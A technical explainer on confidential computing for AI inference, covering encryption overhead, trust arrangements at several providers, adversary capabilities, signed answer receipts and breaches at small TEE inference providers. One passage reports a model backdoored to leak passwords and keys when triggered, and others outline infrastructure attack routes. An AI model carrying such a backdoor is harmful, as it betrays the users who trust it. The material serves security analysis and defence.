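Patches and graphs work best when the model stays in GPU memory. If it doesn't fit, the server has to keep sending weights or KV-cache data from the CPU. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a model with 132 GB of weights ran on an 80 GB H100, confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2%, because the GPU had to wait while the CPU encrypted each layer.

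PipeLLM encrypts the weights again for each transfer, even though they don't change, because sending the same ciphertext every time would break the rule against reusing IVs and make replay possible. It encrypts each layer before the GPU needs it, which is possible because serving software moves data in regular patterns, such as one layer after another.

The difficulty is that each ciphertext works only at one position in the message count. Suppose the counters on both sides stand at 5:

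1. PipeLLM predicts that layer 3 will be needed soon. It encrypts the layer with IV 8, which leaves room for a few small messages first.
2. Two small messages use IVs 5 and 6.
3. The serving software requests layer 3. PipeLLM sends a one-byte dummy message with IV 7, followed by the finished ciphertext with IV 8.

If the counter has already passed 8, PipeLLM discards the ciphertext and encrypts the layer again. It also blocks writes to the original data so that it can detect any change that would make the ciphertext out of date. PipeLLM keeps each ciphertext in the VM's private memory until it is needed, because otherwise the host could see a discarded message and a real one with the same IV.

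PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6% without changes to the serving software. Most of the remaining loss came from copying, which reached only about 40 GB per second even when the ciphertext was ready. In a test where PipeLLM always predicted the wrong order, throughput fell by only 8.3%.

The method's dummy messages reveal new information to the host, namely when the server is moving data in and out of GPU memory and how often the predictions fail. Tan and colleagues say the security consequences are still unclear.

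### The price per token

If a confidential GPU costs the same per hour as an ordinary one, a loss in throughput raises the cost of each token by a factor of 1 / (1 − loss). A 3% loss makes tokens about 3% more expensive, and a 39% loss makes them 64% more expensive. A cloud provider may also charge extra for confidential machines.

For a small model, a confidential VM without a GPU can be cheaper. Chrapek and colleagues compared the H100 with Intel processors running the same 7-billion-parameter model under TDX, using 2025 cloud prices. The GPU was much faster, but cost up to twice as much per token when handling few requests at a time. The costs were equal at 128 simultaneous requests. With longer prompts, the GPU became cheaper at far fewer requests. At four simultaneous requests, doubling the prompt length changed the CPU's cost advantage from 86% to a 10% disadvantage.

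## Who is protected from whom in deployed services

Confidential mode keeps the host out of the VM, but it doesn't separate the parties whose secrets are processed inside. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs explain in their paper on confidential inference that running a model requires full access to the weights, the prompt and the answer. The software in the VM can therefore read all three, and whoever approves that software decides what happens to them.

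NVIDIA describes a three-way lack of trust. Model owners worry that the data centre will steal their weights. Data owners worry about both the data centre and the model owner. The data centre worries that a tenant's program will attack its servers. Deployed services address different parts of this problem.

| Arrangement | Who controls the hardware | Who approves the software | Who could still cheat |
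|---|---|---|---|
| A customer hides prompts from the model provider and the cloud | Usually a cloud provider | Usually the model provider | The model provider, by approving software that logs prompts |
| A developer hides weights from the customer or data centre that runs them | The customer or data centre | The developer, and ideally the customer too | The customer, by attacking the hardware, or the developer, by approving software that leaks the customer's data |
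| A developer protects weights in its own fleet | The developer or its cloud providers | The developer's engineers | An insider who can get code approved, or a cloud provider the design relies on |

### Prompts hidden from the model provider

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, runs its models for business customers on dedicated machines in a service called Model Vault. On 16 September 2026 it launched an encrypted version that combines an Intel or AMD confidential VM with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, as Kerner reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026).

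The customer's client software checks the VM's attestation evidence and encrypts the prompt to the public key in that evidence, much as a key broker does with a weight key. The client uses Oblivious HTTP, a standard that encrypts each request separately from the connection that carries it. The load balancer has access to the ciphertext and a few routing headers. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, a VM shares its private key only with other VMs that have passed attestation, so Cohere can add servers without holding the key.

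Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that customers don't have to trust, but they do have to trust the pipeline that builds the VM image and the programs inside the image. Cohere runs that pipeline and registers the approved measurements with Intel's attestation service. If Cohere registered the measurements of an image that logged prompts, the client would accept that image because its measurements would match.

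Cohere's answer is to let outsiders inspect the code, rebuild the image and compare the hashes, which works only for public code. The documentation describes the build pipeline and the programs in the VM as open source, but Kerner reports that Cohere still plans to open the full serving software. Customers have to take Cohere's word for any part that remains closed. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies is also closed, and Cohere says attestation can show its version but outsiders cannot audit it.

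Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens once at boot or for every request, but Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that the client checks before it sends anything and that every response comes with a certificate for the environment that served it. Cohere can still see the model's name, the timing of requests and the number of bytes.

Cohere also tells customers that a court couldn't make it hand over prompts, because it has no readable copy. This is a good argument for past prompts, but it doesn't cover an order to release a new version that records future ones. Public source code would be the customer's main protection against such an order.

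### Other providers and other chips

OpenAI began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts and answers in attested environments and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. The product is still in alpha and has no published price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026). Neither report identifies the hardware, so it isn't clear how much of the evidence about NVIDIA's GPUs applies.

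Google says that the CPUs in its Private AI Compute use a TEE based on AMD hardware, but that large models run on TPUs, its own accelerators, in a "hardened" platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Those TPUs do not use NVIDIA's protected region, session keys or attestation reports.

NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. The review covered the TPU platform but not the platform based on AMD SEV-SNP, the technology that Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall attacked a year later. The reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the leak could identify users under certain conditions, and that Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users adds noise. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open alternative, argues that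 outsiders can't easily check Google's promises because Google's code is closed and the company offers no compiled version for inspection.

Apple and Meta also run private AI clouds, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Apple's system, Private Cloud Compute, runs on servers with Apple's own chips, so the measurements of NVIDIA's GPUs are of little use in assessing it either.

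### Weights hidden from the customer who runs them

Some customers won't send their data to an outside service, and some developers won't hand over their weights. Confidential computing lets the model run in the customer's data centre without letting the customer copy its weights.

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Its purpose is to protect "the model from the customer", according to OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, quoted in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the key to the weights only to a machine whose attestation evidence meets them. The developer can later withdraw access, at least from machines that don't already hold the key.

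OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let outsiders confirm which source code they are running, but don't show that the code is secure.

The public demonstration shows much less than OPAQUE's own tests. It runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary Python process, so nothing isolates them from each other. It also uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests pass, but they check only the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. A developer would have to repeat the exchange on the machine that will hold the weights.

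Even a full hardware test doesn't solve the problem of extracted attestation keys, because a broker would accept signatures made with them. Here the customer who might steal the model also owns the building, so the developer can't restrict physical access to the server. The Weight Custody Manifest is therefore a better defence against careless copying by the customer, or an outsider breaking into the customer's network, than against a customer determined to steal the model.

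NVIDIA's design for confidential containers covers the software around the model. Companies commonly run AI services on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers, which are packaged programs. Ordinary containers share the host's operating system, and an administrator can open a command line inside them. NVIDIA's design instead puts each pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes manages together, in its own small confidential VM:

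1. The host starts a VM with a minimal operating system, which leaves fewer programs to attack.
2. The VM downloads and unpacks the containers itself, so the host never handles readable copies.
3. A policy inside the VM limits which requests from the host it will obey.
4. The VM obtains the weight key through attestation and loads the model.

If the policy in the third step allowed the host to open a command line, an administrator could read the weights without breaking any encryption. The VM also protects the data centre, since a malicious workload would have to break out of it to reach the host.

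The customer still has to consider the developer, who could approve a container that sends the customer's records back over the network. Both sides therefore need to check the same software before they supply their secrets. In VAST Data's DataEnclave, announced in September 2026 and built on NVIDIA's technology, the customer's keys protect the data and the developer's keys protect the weights, according to Decideo's *VAST Data lance DataEnclave*. Because the keys are separate, neither side can start the job alone. Once both have released their keys, the safety of the data and weights depends on the software they agreed to run.

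### Weights protected inside the developer's own fleet

A developer that serves its own model doesn't have to protect the weights from a customer who hosts them, but it does have to load them onto thousands of servers whose code many employees can change. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a way to shrink the part of the system that has to be trusted.

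Most of Anthropic's inference software would run outside the trusted area, where engineers could change it often. A small program called the loader would run in a separate VM, where it would decrypt the weights and prompts, pass them to the accelerator and return encrypted answers. To the rest of the system, it would look like an accelerator. The loader would accept only programs signed by an automated build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. An intruder who took over the main inference software could send requests to the loader but couldn't ask it for the weights.

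The sketch relies on the cloud providers more than Cohere's service does. Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and that methods for sharing encrypted memory with them were not well established. In the meantime, Anthropic would depend on its providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. A TPM would still show that the loader had started with the right code. That helps against an intruder in Anthropic's own systems, but a dishonest cloud administrator who controlled the hypervisor might be able to read the loader's memory.

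*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that when a developer runs a model on several kinds of chips, the model is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre in use. The model's weights are the same on every machine, so a thief can steal them from whichever is least protected.

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that the think tank RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers such as hostile states. Confidential computing is one measure among many. For the level below, which addresses organised crime and insiders, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack.

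Anthropic suggests one such extra measure, a cap on how fast data can leave servers that hold readable weights. At 1 MB per second, for example, copying 140 GB would take 39 hours, while a normal answer needs only a few kilobytes. A cap enforced by a separate system would slow a thief even if the thief's code had valid signatures.

### What each adversary can reach

The table applies to a well-configured service with NVIDIA GPUs, an encrypted link to the user that ends inside the VM, and a weight key that the owner releases only after attestation. "Results" covers both reading and changing answers.

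| Adversary | Weights | Prompts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator using ordinary tools | Stopped: the disk and VM memory are encrypted, and firewalls close the GPU's memory | Stopped: only the VM can decrypt them, though their length is visible | Stopped: encryption hides them and tags reveal changes |
| Malicious hypervisor | Partly stopped: the design blocks it, but flaws in SEV-SNP have let it in | Partly stopped: the same flaws, and the tokenizer can leak text on Intel processors | Partly stopped: the same flaws, and it can delay or withhold answers |
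| Person with physical access | Partly stopped: a PCIe recorder gets ciphertext, but a memory interposer can help forge evidence and obtain the key | Partly stopped: an interposer can expose VM memory or make a fake server look genuine | Partly stopped: a fake server could read or invent answers |
| Insider who can sign software | Not stopped: approved code can copy them | Not stopped: approved code can log them | Not stopped: approved code can alter them or use another model |
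| Ordinary API user | Partly stopped: the user can't read the file but can imitate the model from its answers | Partly stopped: only software separates users who share a VM | Partly stopped: a bug could expose another user's answers |
| Chip manufacturer | Not stopped: false evidence could obtain the key | Not stopped: false evidence could attract prompts to an open server | Not stopped: false evidence could vouch for invented answers |

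A chip manufacturer would also need a way to receive the traffic, for instance by working with the operator, so its row describes a capability rather than a likely event. The insider's row depends most on how a company organises itself. Cheating is harder when several engineers review the code, the source is public and a second company must approve each version, but the hardware enforces whatever those people approve.

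The design Anthropic sketches would provide weaker protection than the first two rows of the table show, because it relies on the cloud provider's hypervisor. A Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode would provide weaker protection than the third row shows, because the links between its GPUs are unencrypted.

### What can be proved about an answer

The AES-GCM tags between the GPU and the VM, and the encryption between the VM and the user, are good evidence that nobody changed an answer on its way to the user. They are not evidence that the answer came from the model the customer paid for, because they would be equally valid if the VM had run a cheaper one.

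To show that a stated model produced the answer, the service needs a record that ties the two together. Suppose the VM creates a signing key s, and puts a hash of the matching public key in its attestation evidence. It could then return a receipt with each answer:

receipt = Sign_s(H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(answer) ‖ time)

A customer can believe the receipt if four conditions hold:

1. The CPU and GPU evidence is genuine and comes from the same machine.
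2. The evidence covers the driver and the inference program, as well as the firmware.
3. That program computes the hash from the weights it loads, and nobody can replace them afterwards.
4. The signing key has never left the VM.

The customer also needs a trustworthy hash to compare against. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that download open-weight models to check a cryptographic signature before testing the model's behaviour. They write in a joint paper that no amount of testing "establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves", as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). According to the same article, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented GPU. The altered model disclosed passwords and keys when its input contained a trigger. Comparing hashes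 would show that this file differs from Alibaba's original, but it wouldn't detect a backdoor added by the original developer.

Cohere's certificates identify the environment, the policy applied and the time of the check, and customers can keep them for audits. Cohere doesn't mention including a hash of the answer. The certificate is enough for a customer who received the answer over the encrypted connection and trusts their own records. It is weaker evidence in a dispute, because the customer also has the key that Oblivious HTTP uses to protect the answer, and could have written the answer and produced a valid authentication tag for it. A signed receipt would settle the dispute, because only the VM could have made it.

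OPAQUE is working on a standard format for such evidence. OPAQUE (2026) says its TRACE format, announced in August and contributed to the Linux Foundation, records what software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an AI agent used. The company points out that owning the weights and the server doesn't prove that the approved model ran unmodified. A receipt in any format still depends on the four conditions, including that the program that writes it must record what happened truthfully.

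Cryptography may eventually offer another form of protection. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a client send work to an untrusted server, keep the prompt private and check the result. The protocol is for open-weight models, so it wouldn't help a developer who wants to keep the weights secret.

### Bugs and bypasses at working services

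Several small providers already sell inference in TEEs, and two of them suffered attacks in autumn 2026. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) traces both attacks to software or configuration.

Phala's case became known after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to model providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

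At NEAR AI, the TEE was working. The company served models with SGLang, which has an administrative route for updating a model's weights. Data sent to that route can run as code, so the route is supposed to have a password, but NEAR AI never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach an administrative route from outside and run malicious code. The measurements of the approved software would have looked correct throughout, because the flaws were in that software.

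Because NEAR AI's code was public, the app maker teemoon had been able to review it. Teemoon noted the missing password in August and, in September, that only the proxy stood between those routes and the outside, but it missed the code-execution bug and the flaw in the proxy. Apart from one audit of dstack in 2025, Miller knows of no professional audit of the software these providers use.

In a third case, Venice, which resells confidential inference, promised end-to-end encryption, but the key for encrypting the answer was in a header outside the encrypted request. Venice's server rewrote that header every time, so an insider could have inserted their own key and read the answers, even though the encryption itself was correct. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this.

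### Approved code that reports on users

Providers also want to detect misuse, which requires a program to read the prompts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing automatically reads related requests together, because a harmful plan may not be visible in any single one. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff receive the category and severity of an alert but not the text. Customers hold the stored content or its encryption keys.

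Attestation can help if it covers the monitoring program, because customers could then check what the program sends out, but it can't determine what the program should send. OpenAI already makes one exception to its promise not to keep customers' content. It retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, includes appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially difficult because each new version could change what leaves the VM.

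In August 2026, Anthropic instead required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September it announced a system that stores the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys and sends monitoring alerts to the customer, as 凤凰网 also reports. Customer-held keys protect the stored records but don't by themselves hide a prompt from the provider while the model is processing it.

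### Copying a model through its answers

By training a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, an API user can copy much of the stronger model's behaviour without access to its weights. The leading American labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

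Confidential computing can't prevent distillation, because the service has to give users the model's answers. It could also make distillation harder to detect, since a provider that can't read the prompts can't check them for systematic copying. Rate limits still work, and an approved monitoring program inside the VM could search for suspicious patterns, but customers would have to accept a program that reads their prompts to protect the provider's model.
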